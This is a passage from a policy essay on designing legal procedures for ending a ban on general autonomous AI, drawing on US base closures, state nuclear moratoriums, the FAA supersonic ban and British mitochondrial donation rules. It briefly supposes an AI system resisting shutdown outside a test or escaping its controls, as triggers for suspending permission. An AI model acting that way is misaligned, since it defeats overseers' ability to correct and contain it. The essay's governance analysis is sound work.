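The rule against reissuing could also block a finding that new evidence supports. Congress might decide that an agency's tests were too short and reject its finding that AI is safe. If the agency then ran better tests for three years and reached the same conclusion, a court or Congress might treat the second finding as substantially the same as the first. An exit clause should say that Congress's rejection of one finding does not bar another based on new evidence.

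The fast procedure applies only to decisions that count as rules. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA give California waivers to set its own vehicle standards. The agency had long treated these waivers as individual decisions that Congress did not need to review, but in February 2025 it sent three of them to Congress as rules. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* reports that the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises senators on procedure, both concluded that the waivers were not rules, but Congress still cancelled them.

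The EPA then tried to reclassify four more California waivers as rules. On 2 September 2026 a federal court in Washington temporarily stopped it. Mondaq's *District Court Enjoins EPA From Reclassifying California's Clean Air Act Waivers* notes that the order does not bind Congress, where resolutions against the four waivers are pending. A drafter should state whether a finding about the AI ban is a rule, though a determined majority in the legislature could ignore that provision.

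### A default that depends on the evidence

The Atomic Energy Act contains both procedures. Under its section 123, the United States must have a cooperation agreement with a country before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel there. If the agreement meets nine standards against the spread of nuclear weapons, it takes effect after Congress has been in session for 90 days, unless Congress enacts a law to block it. Congress has never enacted one. If the president exempts the country from any of the standards, the agreement needs Congress's approval.

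India had tested nuclear weapons and did not allow international inspections of all its nuclear facilities, so its agreement fell in the second group. Congress approved it in autumn 2008, by 298 to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate.

An AI law could use the same idea. A small relaxation that met every test in the statute might take effect unless Congress blocked it, while anything else would need a vote. This would save Congress time, but a president who wanted to avoid a vote would have a strong reason to claim that a relaxation met all the tests. The tests would therefore have to be as measurable as possible.

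### Military base closures

Congress's most successful use of an expert commission was to close military bases that the armed forces no longer needed. Closing a base saves every taxpayer a little but costs one district a lot, so that district's representative fights hard to keep the base open and few others care. A 1977 law effectively stopped large closures by requiring long studies before each one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*.

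In 1988 Congress tried a commission instead. The steps varied a little between rounds, but in the later ones they were as follows:

1. The secretary of defense proposes a list of bases to close or shrink, using criteria set in advance.
2. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, checks the department's data.
3. An independent commission holds public hearings, visits bases, and can add or remove names.
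4. The president accepts the whole list or returns it to the commission. If the president does not send a list to Congress in time, the round ends.
5. The list takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution rejecting all of it within 45 days.

No member could save a single base by amendment. Roll Call (2015) explains that this kept any state from gaining an advantage through its influence in Congress or better lobbying.

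In every round of defense base closures, opponents forced a vote and lost by a wide margin (Congressional Research Service, *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure*, 2015).

| Round | Chamber that voted | For rejecting the list | Against rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | House | 43 | 381 |
| 1991 | House | 60 | 364 |
| 1993 | Senate | 12 | 83 |
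| 1995 | House | 75 | 343 |
| 2005 | House | 85 | 324 |

All five lists took effect. Lockwood (2002) reports in *Military Base Closures* that the first four covered 97 major bases and that the Defense Department had finished the work on schedule by 2001. The department later claimed that the five rounds together saved $12 billion a year. The Government Accountability Office found the department's figures unreliable, and the 2005 commission concluded that the department had "vastly overestimated" the savings from its list.

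The base-closure procedure worked partly because most members of Congress already agreed that some bases should close, and the commission let them stop fighting over which ones. There is no such agreement that an AI ban should end, so the same procedure would let a commission decide whether to end it while Congress stayed silent. Wrongly ending the ban could also be catastrophic, while closing the wrong base is only expensive. For both reasons, the success of base closures is poor evidence that an AI ban should end if Congress does nothing.

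The record does support some of the details. In 1988 the secretary of defense appointed the commission, and members of Congress complained that it had chosen bases for partisan reasons. From 1990 the president appointed the commissioners, in consultation with congressional leaders and with the Senate's consent. Congress's auditors also checked the data, which gave members a source of evidence other than the department that wanted the closures.

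Congress never rejected a list of base closures, but it controlled whether a list would be drawn up at all. One law authorised the 1988 round, a second authorised the next three, and a third authorised the 2005 round. The last authority expired in 2006. The Defense Department asked for another round every year from 2013 to 2017, and Congress refused each time. If an AI agency could act only when Congress invited it to, members could keep the ban indefinitely without voting on the evidence.

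### Yucca Mountain

Congress can approve a recommendation that is never carried out. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 set out how the country would choose a place to bury its most radioactive waste. The secretary of energy would recommend a site to the president, who would recommend it to Congress. The host state then had 60 days to object. If the state didn't object, the choice became final without a vote. If it objected, the site was rejected unless Congress overrode the objection by joint resolution. In 1987 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

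Bush recommended the site in February 2002, and Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, objected in April. In May the House voted 306 to 117 for a resolution to override the objection. In July the Senate voted 60 to 39 to take up the resolution and then passed it, and Bush signed it.

The Energy Department still needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and applied for one in 2008. By then Harry Reid of Nevada led the Senate majority, and Barack Obama, who opposed the project, won the presidency that autumn. His administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the work. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the commission to continue its review with the money it had left. The commission's staff concluded by 2015 that the design met nearly all the technical requirements but that the department lacked some of the land and water rights, and the repository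 has still not been built.

Ending an AI ban would be unlikely to stall in this way, because private companies would pay for the development. A similar stall is more likely if Congress ends the ban by letting companies apply for licences, because a president who disliked the decision could leave the licensing office short of staff, or Congress could refuse to fund it. The law should specify what happens to an application that nobody has decided within a set time. For general autonomous AI, it is probably safest to treat such an application as refused and let the applicant ask a court to order a decision.

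Nevada's objection forced a vote on a decision that would otherwise not have needed one. An AI law that let small relaxations take effect without a vote could give the agency's scientific advisers a similar power, so that an objection from, say, a third of them would send a recommendation to Congress. Recommendations that nearly all the advisers supported could still proceed quickly.

### How the European Union divides the power

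The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change a computing threshold but not the list of banned practices. The Act presumes that general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks, so their developers face extra safety duties. Article 51 lets the Commission change that number by a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law under a power that legislators have granted.

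The Commission consults experts from the member states before it adopts the change. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more. An objection from either stops the change. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, which is 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote for the Commission. The Council needs a qualified majority of governments. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

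This is the kind of one-chamber veto that the US Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*. European legislators can object much more easily than members of Congress because they have no presidential veto to override.

The EU AI Act bans certain AI practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. Under Article 112, the Commission must assess every year whether the list of banned practices needs to change and report to the Parliament and the Council. To add or remove a practice, the Commission must propose a new law, which both must pass. If they cannot agree, the list stays as it is.

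The division follows a general principle of the EU treaties, under which legislators may delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law. The EU's Court of Justice has held that rules requiring political choices are essential. That is close to Rehnquist's position in the *Benzene* case, a position that never won a majority on the US Supreme Court. EU legislators therefore probably could not give the Commission an open-ended power to end a ban on general autonomous AI. But if they defined the ban by a computing threshold and let the Commission adjust it, the Commission could exempt many systems by raising the threshold, unless the Parliament or the Council objected in time.

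### A draft two-stage procedure

The following procedure for the United States combines the parts that have worked elsewhere. It assumes that Congress has banned general autonomous AI by statute and defined the highest acceptable level of risk.

1. An expert commission in the legislative branch reviews the evidence every year. The four party leaders in Congress each appoint two of its eight members for six-year terms.
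2. Developers send their test results directly to the commission, and two outside laboratories run separate tests and publish what they find.
3. Three-quarters of the serving members can recommend one step at a time. The first step would allow only models that developers host themselves, and a later one would allow the release of weights. Members who disagree publish their reasons.
4. The recommendation has no legal effect. It obliges the leaders of both chambers to introduce a joint resolution, with wording fixed in the Act, approving that step.
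5. Committees hear the laboratories and the dissenting members. Each chamber then holds a recorded vote within 60 days in session, without amendments or a filibuster.
6. If Congress passes the resolution and the president signs it, the step becomes lawful for three years. The ban then returns unless Congress renews the permission by the same procedure.
7. If Congress rejects the resolution or does nothing, the ban continues, and the commission can try again after a year.

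Britain's Parliament similarly approves some regulations whose wording it cannot amend. Congress could still repeal the ban by an ordinary law at any time.

Members might approve whatever the commission recommended without looking at the evidence. Rejecting a base-closure list never won more than 21% of the votes cast, which could mean that the lists were good or that most members had nothing at stake. If Congress just copies the commission, its vote adds no protection, regardless of either body's error rate. The outside laboratories and published dissents give members grounds to disagree with the commission, and a recorded vote lets voters hold members responsible if the decision goes wrong. But Congress cannot force its members to read a test report, and either chamber could drop the hearing by changing its rules.

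This design risks deadlock, because three of the eight commissioners, a majority of either chamber, or a president whose veto is not overridden could each keep the ban in place. Someone who thinks that delay causes many deaths would find this too strict, and could lower the commission's threshold to five votes. Only serving members count toward the threshold, which keeps a party leader from blocking a recommendation by leaving seats empty. With all eight seats filled, six members must agree, so at least two must come from each party's appointees. If one party filled none of its four seats, it would lose its influence on the commission, because three of the other party's appointees could make a recommendation alone.

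The president could not dismiss the commissioners to get a different answer. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, officials who decide whether a ban ends almost certainly have to be under the president's control, but these commissioners would only make a recommendation. That recommendation would start a timetable in Congress that each chamber has the power to set for itself. The president would keep the veto, but would have to use it publicly against a finding already on the record.

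The commission would be more exposed to pressure from Congress, which stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Funding for six years at a time would help, though a later Congress could take the money back. Pressure from industry is harder to deal with. The Act could forbid members to work for AI developers for several years after they leave, but a strict rule would put off some of the people who know most.

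Choosing one step at a time also limits the commission's own power. If it could bundle the release of weights with a popular medical exception, members of Congress would have to accept or reject both. The base-closure commission needed a bundle to overcome local interests, but here a bundle would only help the experts get more than Congress wanted.

Bringing the ban back has to be easier than ending it. The three-year limit lets Congress restore the ban by doing nothing. For emergencies, the Act could also require the secretary of energy to suspend a permission after finding that a system had resisted shutdown outside a test or that an outsider had stolen a model's weights. The suspension would last until the commission recommended ending it and Congress approved. The Act would have to assign this role to the secretary rather than the commission, because a body inside Congress cannot change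 companies' legal rights. A president who wanted development to continue might discourage the finding, so the Act should let a court order the secretary to make it when the evidence is clear.

The suspension might count as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Congress could then cancel it by simple majority with the president's signature, and the secretary could not issue a similar suspension when the next system failed. The Act would have to exempt suspensions from that procedure.

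Developers could not be sure that a three-year permission would be renewed, so it would discourage some investment, for the reason Majone gave. Congress could make later permissions longer if the first passed without serious trouble. None of this would recover weights that a developer had already released, so Congress should allow their release last and only on much stronger evidence.

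## What happened to bans on nuclear plants and supersonic flight that an agency could end?

Several American states passed bans on new nuclear plants that would end once an official found that the waste could be disposed of permanently. Some of these bans are still in force. Legislatures ended the others decades after passing them, although the country still had no permanent place for the waste. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also kept its ban on civil supersonic flight over land for decades. It could have proposed repealing the ban at any time after 1973, but did so only in 2026, after a president ordered it to.

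### California's trigger finding

A reactor's spent fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. American utilities had expected to send it for reprocessing, so they built only small storage pools, which began to fill up when reprocessing did not develop as expected. In 1976 California's legislature responded by forbidding new nuclear plants until the state energy commission made certain findings, including one about reprocessing and one about permanent disposal. The law exempted four reactors that utilities were already building.

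The disposal condition is in the California Public Resources Code's *Section 25524.2* (2019), which sets out this procedure:

1. The commission finds that a technology for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste exists, that someone has demonstrated it, and that the federal government has approved it. A working disposal site does not have to exist yet.
2. The commission reports its finding and reasons to the legislature, where committees review them.
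3. The commission may license new plants 100 legislative days later, unless a majority of the members of either house votes to reject the finding.
4. A house that rejects the finding must give its reasons and, as far as possible, tell the commission how to put the problem right. The commission then re-examines the evidence.
5. If the commission reaches the same conclusion, it may license plants after another 100 legislative days, unless both houses pass a statute declaring the finding void.

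One house of California's legislature can send a weak finding back to the commission, but if the commission reconsiders and still thinks it is right, stopping it takes both houses and normally the governor's signature. Congress could copy the requirement that both houses act, but not the power of one house to send a finding back, because the Supreme Court struck down one-house vetoes of federal decisions in *Chadha*. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency whose rule is rejected may not issue substantially the same rule again, whereas California's commission gets the legislature's reasons and another chance.

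Nobody has used the procedure to end the ban, which is now 50 years old. The commission concluded in 1978 that the required technology did not exist. *AB 2647* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' analysis of a pending bill, confirms that the commission has not found otherwise since.

Two utilities sued in 1978, arguing that federal law left states no power to impose such a ban. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) reports that the decision surprised many observers. Justice White wrote that only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but states may decide whether a power plant is needed and worth its cost. He accepted that California's reasons were economic. If the storage pools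 filled up and the spent fuel had nowhere else to go, reactors would have to shut down, and customers would have paid for plants that could not run.

Legally, the finding is about whether nuclear power is a sound investment. The state could not have imposed the ban because it considered reactors dangerous, and the commission could not have ended it by finding them safe. California's law therefore shows how a trigger finding works in practice, but it shows little about how officials judge whether a technology has become safe.

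The ruling also describes how trigger findings can burden the companies they affect. The justices agreed to hear the case before the commission had made any finding in the companies' favour, because a new plant took 12 to 14 years to plan. A utility would have had to spend millions of dollars without knowing whether the finding would come in time. An AI developer deciding whether to pay for ten years of safety research would face the same risk.

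### How the other state bans ended

Rhode Island restricted new nuclear plants in 1974, California in 1976, and twelve more states later, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors. Some states banned construction outright, while others required a vote of the legislature, a referendum or a federal site for the waste. The table covers eight states, including all those whose bans ended or narrowed between 2016 and 2026.

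| State | Main condition for a new plant | Who judged it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A demonstrated, federally approved means of waste disposal | Energy commission, unless the legislature objected | Still in force |
| Wisconsin | A disposal site with room for the state's waste, and a benefit to electricity customers | Public service commission | The legislature repealed it in 2016 |
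| Kentucky | A federally approved means of waste disposal | Public service commission | The legislature replaced disposal with storage in 2017 |
| Montana | Strict safety and waste requirements, then a statewide vote | State regulators, then voters | The legislature repealed it in 2021 |
| West Virginia | A national disposal site that had worked safely for two years | Public service commission | The legislature repealed it in 2022 |
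| Connecticut | A federally approved means of waste disposal | Environment commissioner | The legislature exempted the site of the state's one operating plant in 2022 |
| Illinois | A federally approved means of waste disposal, or a specific statute | Director of the state environment agency | The legislature allowed small reactors in 2023 and all reactors under a law signed in 2026 |
| New Jersey | A safe disposal method that met federal standards | Environment commissioner | The legislature replaced disposal with storage in 2026 |

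Illinois ended its nuclear ban in two steps. In 2023 Governor J.B. Pritzker vetoed a bill that would have lifted it completely, but Morgan Lewis' *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation* (2025) notes that he agreed to a compromise later that year. It allowed reactors of up to 300 megawatts, about a third the size of a conventional one. In 2025 the legislature voted to remove the remaining limits. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Understanding Nuclear Moratoriums* (2026) reports that when Pritzker signed that law in early 2026, he also called for at least two gigawatts of new nuclear capacity. No company had finished a small reactor in Illinois by then, so the first step had given the legislature no evidence of how such reactors perform.

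In 1978, Montana voters passed an initiative that gave the final decision on any nuclear plant to a statewide vote. Legislators removed that requirement in 2021. Elected representatives and the public can therefore disagree about who should end a ban, even when no expert agency is involved.

Twelve states still had restrictions on nuclear plants at the end of 2025, and seven of them considered changes that year, according to *State Activities in Nuclear Overview* (2025) from GAIN, a federal programme that helps the nuclear industry. World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* lists eight states that still had long-standing bans after Illinois and New Jersey acted. Connecticut and New York also restrict building in parts of each state. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101* reports that Oregon's ban requires both a federal waste repository and a statewide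 vote, which makes it among the hardest to end.

### Did any agency ever make the required finding?

No agency finding ended the statewide bans in Wisconsin, Kentucky, West Virginia and Illinois, because all four were still in force when legislators changed them. The table wrongly suggests that the same is true of New Jersey.

New Jersey's Coastal Area Facility Review Act of 1973 allowed the state's environment commissioner to approve a nuclear plant on the coast only after finding that its method of radioactive waste disposal would be safe and would meet federal standards. By 2026 this amounted to a ban because, according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026), the condition "could not be met".

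Yet a commissioner had once found that a project met all the Act's requirements. In 1974 two utilities applied to build the Hope Creek plant on the Delaware River, and the commissioner reached that conclusion after two public hearings. A review board unanimously agreed in January 1976, and the state issued the permit in February. Opponents then sued, arguing among other things that there was too little evidence about what would happen to the spent fuel. In *Public Interest Research Group of NJ, Inc. v. State* (1977), the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court said that it could ask only whether the record contained enough evidence, and that it owed the agency "a high degree of deference" on technical matters. The Supreme Court of New Jersey declined to hear a further appeal that year. The utilities had planned two reactors and built one, which the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission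 (NRC) lists among the existing plants at the site.

So officials applied the same condition to the same technology and reached opposite results. The expectation that the federal government would soon take the waste changed between 1976 and 2026, though the disposal technology did not get worse. In the early 1970s an official could reasonably assume that others would soon solve the disposal problem. Fifty years later the United States still has no permanent site for Hope Creek's spent fuel. If the commissioner treated a plan for disposal as disposal itself, he repeated the mistake President Madison made in 1809, when he reopened trade because Britain had promised to withdraw its orders. California's wording guards against this by requiring a technology that someone has already demonstrated.

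The New Jersey case is also the only one in the table in which an agency used its power to grant approval. The courts deferred to the agency's judgement, as the Supreme Court later deferred to federal regulators in *Baltimore Gas*.

### Caution, a badly chosen condition or politics?

One reading is that the commissions were properly cautious. The danger from spent fuel was real and remains so. The federal government was supposed to start collecting the fuel by 1998 and has not done so. A commissioner in Kentucky or Illinois who certified that the problem was solved would have been wrong. On this reading, the trigger findings worked, because officials refused for decades to certify something false.

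These bans were never under much pressure. American utilities ordered hardly any new reactors between the late 1970s and the 2000s, even in states that allowed them, so few companies had a reason to lobby for a finding that would end a ban. An agency with the power to end an AI ban would face developers with billions of dollars at stake from the start.

A better explanation for why the bans lasted so long is that no one they affected controlled the condition for ending them. A utility could make its reactor safer or its finances stronger, but neither it nor the state commission could approve a national waste site. That decision lay with Congress, the president and federal regulators, who deadlocked over Yucca Mountain. In effect, each of these states gave the federal government control over the state's ban, though the federal government had no duty to consider how its delays affected electricity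 in states such as Wisconsin.

The wording of some states' bans made them harder to lift. In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that safe disposal of nuclear waste deep underground was technically feasible. That finding would have helped if the states had required only that disposal be possible, but California requires a demonstrated and approved technology, and West Virginia was stricter still, requiring two years of successful operation. Strict tests reduce the risk of certifying a technology that has not been shown to work, but they also allow a single stalled project to keep a ban in place indefinitely.

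Politics then determined when the bans ended. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance attributes the recent repeals to rising demand for electricity, targets for cutting carbon emissions, and hopes of economic development, none of which concerns waste disposal. Legislators in Kentucky and New Jersey replaced the original disposal condition with an easier one that requires only safe storage.

Whether the legislatures overrode the test or corrected it depends on what the test was for. If the bans were a promise that nobody would create more waste until there was somewhere to put it, the legislatures broke that promise. But a change in the price or supply of electricity was a good reason to reconsider the bans if they were a judgement that nuclear power was a bad investment, as California told the Supreme Court. Legislators also had some new technical evidence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission,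 which concluded in 2014 that the environmental effects of storing spent fuel would mostly be small even if no repository ever opened. Weighing that against the demand for power is the kind of choice Weinberg would have left to politics, and an agency bound to the words of its statute could not have made it.

The repeals are therefore some evidence for keeping a legislature involved, because only a legislature can notice that a condition has stopped making sense and change it. They also show the risk of involving one, since a legislature that wants a technology badly enough can lower the standard instead of waiting for anyone to meet it. The record doesn't show what an agency would do if its condition were clearly met, because that never happened in a state with a statewide ban. People's general preference for the status quo could also explain some of the delay.

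California also shows how a ban can stop officials from finding out whether it should end. In 2021 the state's energy agencies confirmed that nuclear power counted as clean energy under state law, but left it out of their models of the future electricity supply because new plants were illegal. Assembly Bill 2647, which the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications analysed in June 2026, would order the energy commission to study advanced reactors despite the ban. Environmental groups objected that the study as drafted was likely to be biased and incomplete, and that six months was too short for a careful one. The committee agreed about the deadline. A law that required a review every few years from the start would avoid some of this argument, because nobody could take a study alone as a sign that the ban was about to end.

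### Why the FAA banned supersonic flight

An aircraft flying faster than sound (above Mach 1) creates shock waves that merge and reach the ground as a boom like a clap of thunder. The US government tested public reactions to these booms in the 1960s. In Oklahoma City in 1964, aircraft produced about eight booms a day for six months, and by the end roughly a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. The survey results could not determine whether annoying a quarter of a city was acceptable.

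Congress gave the FAA the job of protecting the public from sonic booms, and in 1973 the agency prohibited civil supersonic flight over the United States. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes replacing the ban, explains why the agency prohibited supersonic speed instead of limiting the noise. Researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and the technology to monitor and control booms was poor. Even then, the agency acknowledged that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

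The 1973 rule had no trigger finding and no expiry date. Because it was an agency rule, the FAA could repeal it without waiting for Congress or another government body. The FAA revisited supersonic noise in 1986, 1990, 1994, 2008 and 2020, mostly to consider noise at airports, and kept the ban each time. There was little demand for a change, since Concorde had few buyers and stopped flying in 2003. But the FAA's record counts against the idea that an expert agency will end a ban promptly because it follows the evidence every week. Nobody suffered a visible harm while the ban was in place, so the agency was under little pressure to act. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 required it to examine the noise data every two years from the end of 2020 and determine whether the ban could be amended, but it proposed no repeal until the president ordered one.

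### The order, the proposal and the bills

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with an interim limit on noise. The order set a deadline of 3 December 2025 for the repeal, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency missed the deadline, and its administrator, Bryan Bedford, signed a proposed rule on 30 June 2026.

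Under the proposal, an operator could fly faster than sound over land if the pressure of any boom at the ground did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, roughly a twentieth of Concorde's boom. The operator would have to show this by an FAA-approved method, and the administrator would have to find that it had done so. The operator would also have to obey any conditions the agency attached. The finding would last as long as its basis remained valid, so the operator would not need permission for each flight.

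Operators would at first meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels more slowly in cold air, so a plane at high altitude can fly faster than the speed of sound around it but slower than the speed of sound near the ground. The warmer air below bends the shock wave back upwards. NASA measured this effect in research flights before Boom Supersonic demonstrated it in February 2025. The technique works only at speeds slightly above Mach 1, and the right speed changes with the weather along the route, so a crew with a poor forecast could produce a boom by accident.

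The FAA states the limit to two decimal places, but the evidence for it does not support that much precision. The agency derived the limit from NASA's research flights and from a 1980 study of faint secondary booms that Concorde caused in New England. These data show when a boom has faded to a low rumble, but the FAA says it lacks the data to set a limit based on how much boom people will tolerate. It therefore chose a limit low enough that it did not have to determine what people will tolerate.

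NASA is trying to answer that question with the X-59, an aircraft whose shape keeps its shock waves from merging. AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026) reported in October that the plane had flown at its intended speed of Mach 1.4 and that NASA was preparing to measure its sound. NASA will then fly it over selected communities and ask residents what they think of the noise. The FAA would not allow louder designs of this kind in the meantime. The international aviation body does not expect to finish its own standard for them until 2031, and the FAA decided not to wait.

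The president told the FAA to conclude that the ban on overland supersonic flight should end, so the agency did not reach that decision independently. Before writing its proposal, it held eight listening sessions with manufacturers and trade associations. The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reports that environmental groups and noise campaigners have signalled that they will oppose the result. The agency still had considerable control over what would replace the ban, and its expertise and statutory duty mattered in that choice. It replaced the ban with a strict limit and refused to permit noise that nobody had studied.

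Congress has been working on the same change. The House passed the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act in March 2026, according to the Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The bill has sponsors from both parties in each chamber. It would require the FAA to permit supersonic flights without special authorisation if no sonic boom reaches the ground, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026). The Senate has not acted on the bill, which will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate does so.

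The bill would matter even after the FAA finished its own rule, because a later administration could restore the old ban with another rule but could not override a statute. The bill and the rule may also differ in what they allow. The FAA would accept a faint boom of up to 0.11 pounds per square foot, while the bill permits flights from which no boom reaches the ground. If the final law did not define "sonic boom", a court would have to decide how faint a pressure wave could be and still count as one. Since *Loper Bright*, the court would not have to accept the FAA's answer.

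In October 2026 the 1973 ban was still in force. The public comment period on the proposal closed on 17 August, and the FAA aims to finish its rules by mid-2027. Even then, airlines could not start supersonic services straight away. The agency has yet to set noise limits for take-off and landing, and it does not expect manufacturers to apply to certify new aircraft until those limits exist.

### How an AI ban differs

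If the FAA has set its limit too high, people will hear unwanted booms for a few months. The agency can then withdraw its findings, and the noise will stop the same day as aircraft slow down. This makes it reasonable to let an agency rely on modest evidence when it ends the ban, and learn from the results.

Nuclear plants are harder to undo than supersonic flights, because the waste remains after a reactor closes. But after a state repeals its ban, a company still has to plan the plant, obtain a federal safety licence and spend years building it, and legislators can change their minds at any point before the reactor starts operating. Most of the safeguards are therefore separate from the ban. Ending a ban on general autonomous AI would be a comparably small step only if a similarly strong licensing system were already in place. Without one, a developer that had prepared in advance could release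 a model's weights within days, and legislators could not recall the copies.

The three technologies also differ in what an official can check. An official can use a microphone to measure whether a flight exceeds 0.11 pounds per square foot, and the noise measured is the harm the ban is meant to prevent. In Finke's terms, that condition is both verifiable and accurate. The nuclear condition was easy to verify, because there was clearly no approved means of disposal, but it had little to do with whether a given reactor was safe. No available measurement of an AI system is as closely tied to its danger as pressure is to a sonic boom.

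Other states and countries also kept running reactors while the state bans on construction were in force, so people could still learn how often reactors fail. If an AI ban covered every country, there would be no such experience to draw on.

From the beginning, the supersonic ban let the FAA authorise individual test flights in limited areas. The agency used that power for Boom's aircraft and again in April 2026, when its *Petition for Authorization To Exceed Mach 1* (2026) granted an authorisation to the company Hermeus. These exceptions produced some of the evidence that the FAA now cites for ending the ban. An AI law could likewise allow a few supervised projects to build systems that remain illegal for everyone else. However, a test flight's sonic booms stop once the plane lands, while an AI system can leave its laboratory if someone steals the weights or the system escapes its controls.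 The agency would therefore need to be satisfied with the test site's security before the first test.

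## How did Britain and the United States decide on mitochondrial donation?

In February 2015 Britain's Parliament voted to allow mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that changes the DNA a child inherits, and left a specialist regulator to decide when clinics could start. Ten months later the US Congress stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application to try it. By July 2025 British doctors had reported eight births, while American doctors still could not legally run a trial.

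Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. They have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers, and faults in it can cause blindness, heart failure and early death. British doctors use a method called pronuclear transfer. They fertilise an egg from the mother and an egg from a donor with healthy mitochondria, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the nuclear DNA from the mother's. The child gets nearly all its genes from its parents, but its mitochondria come almost entirely from the donor. Only a daughter would pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to her own children.

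### Britain's exit clause

British law bars clinics from placing an egg or embryo in a woman if its nuclear or mitochondrial DNA has been altered. When Parliament revised the law in 2008, it allowed ministers to make exceptions by regulation for particular processes, but only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Letting clinics edit embryos to make children taller, for example, would require a new Act.

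Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, ordinary regulations stand unless either House of Parliament votes to annul them. For a list of more sensitive subjects, including mitochondrial donation, both Houses must approve a draft before it becomes law. Members can approve or reject the draft but cannot amend it. Parliament rarely rejects a draft under this affirmative procedure. By 2015, the House of Commons had not rejected any regulations since 1979.

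Researchers at Newcastle University asked the government to use the power in 2010. The government consulted the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the independent regulator that licenses British fertility clinics, which convened a panel of scientists. The panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. According to the Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015), it concluded that the technique would work and found no evidence that it was unsafe. In 2014 the panel still wanted further experiments before any clinic treated a patient.

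The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, reviewed the ethics in 2012. It considered the treatment acceptable if research showed it was likely to be safe and effective, and if families received full information and support. The council's *Media coverage of mitochondrial DNA transfer techniques in the UK* adds that the council wanted clinics to offer the treatment only within a research study, with long-term follow-up of the children.

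The public had two chances to comment. In 2012 the HFEA held workshops and focus groups and put a questionnaire online, and concluded that people generally favoured the treatment if the rules were strict. Combining these results took some judgement, because people who volunteer for an online questionnaire may differ from those in a focus group. In 2014 the government consulted on draft regulations and received 1,857 responses. Of these, 83% ignored the questions and just supported or opposed the treatment, many of them prompted by organised campaigns. The consultation was therefore a poor measure of public opinion, though it could help ministers improve the wording.

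### The votes of 2015

Ministers put the regulations before Parliament on 17 December 2014. The Commons approved them on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, as UK Parliament's *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation* (2015) records. The government counted only changes to nuclear DNA as genetic modification, so it claimed that the treatment did not qualify. Some opponents disputed this claim, including three Conservatives named in BioNews' *MPs vote overwhelmingly in favour of mitochondrial donation*.

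In the House of Lords, the health minister, Earl Howe, opened the debate by citing the three expert reviews and arguing that it would be "cruel and perverse" to make families wait longer than necessary, BioNews' *House of Lords gives green light to mitochondrial donation* reported. The former minister Lord Deben moved to reject the draft regulations until a joint committee of both Houses had examined their safety, legality and definitions. He supported the treatment in principle but objected that, without his motion, the regulations would have gone through a side room without serious scrutiny, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate (2015).

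Peers rejected Deben's amendment on 24 February by 280 votes to 48, and the House then agreed to the regulations. Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat peers voted on both sides, according to the list of votes in UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015). Four of the five bishops who voted supported the amendment.

### The regulator's decisions after the vote

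Parliament had made the treatment lawful only under licence, so the HFEA could still refuse to allow it. Its panel reviewed the evidence a fourth time in 2016 and found the techniques "sufficiently safe" for use in patients, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Mitochondrial donation approved for clinical practice*. The HFEA permitted cautious use that December.

A clinic then needs two further approvals, which the HFEA's *Regulating mitochondrial donation* describes. One committee checks the clinic and its embryologists, and another decides whether the clinic may treat a particular patient, who must face a significant risk of passing on serious disease. Newcastle received its licence in March 2017, and the HFEA approved the first two patients nearly a year later, as BioNews' *Women selected for mitochondrial donation in UK* reported.

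British legislators first decided whether mitochondrial donation was acceptable in principle, and the regulator later decided whether the evidence was good enough. In the United States, ratification happens in the reverse order, with an agency finishing its assessment before Congress votes.

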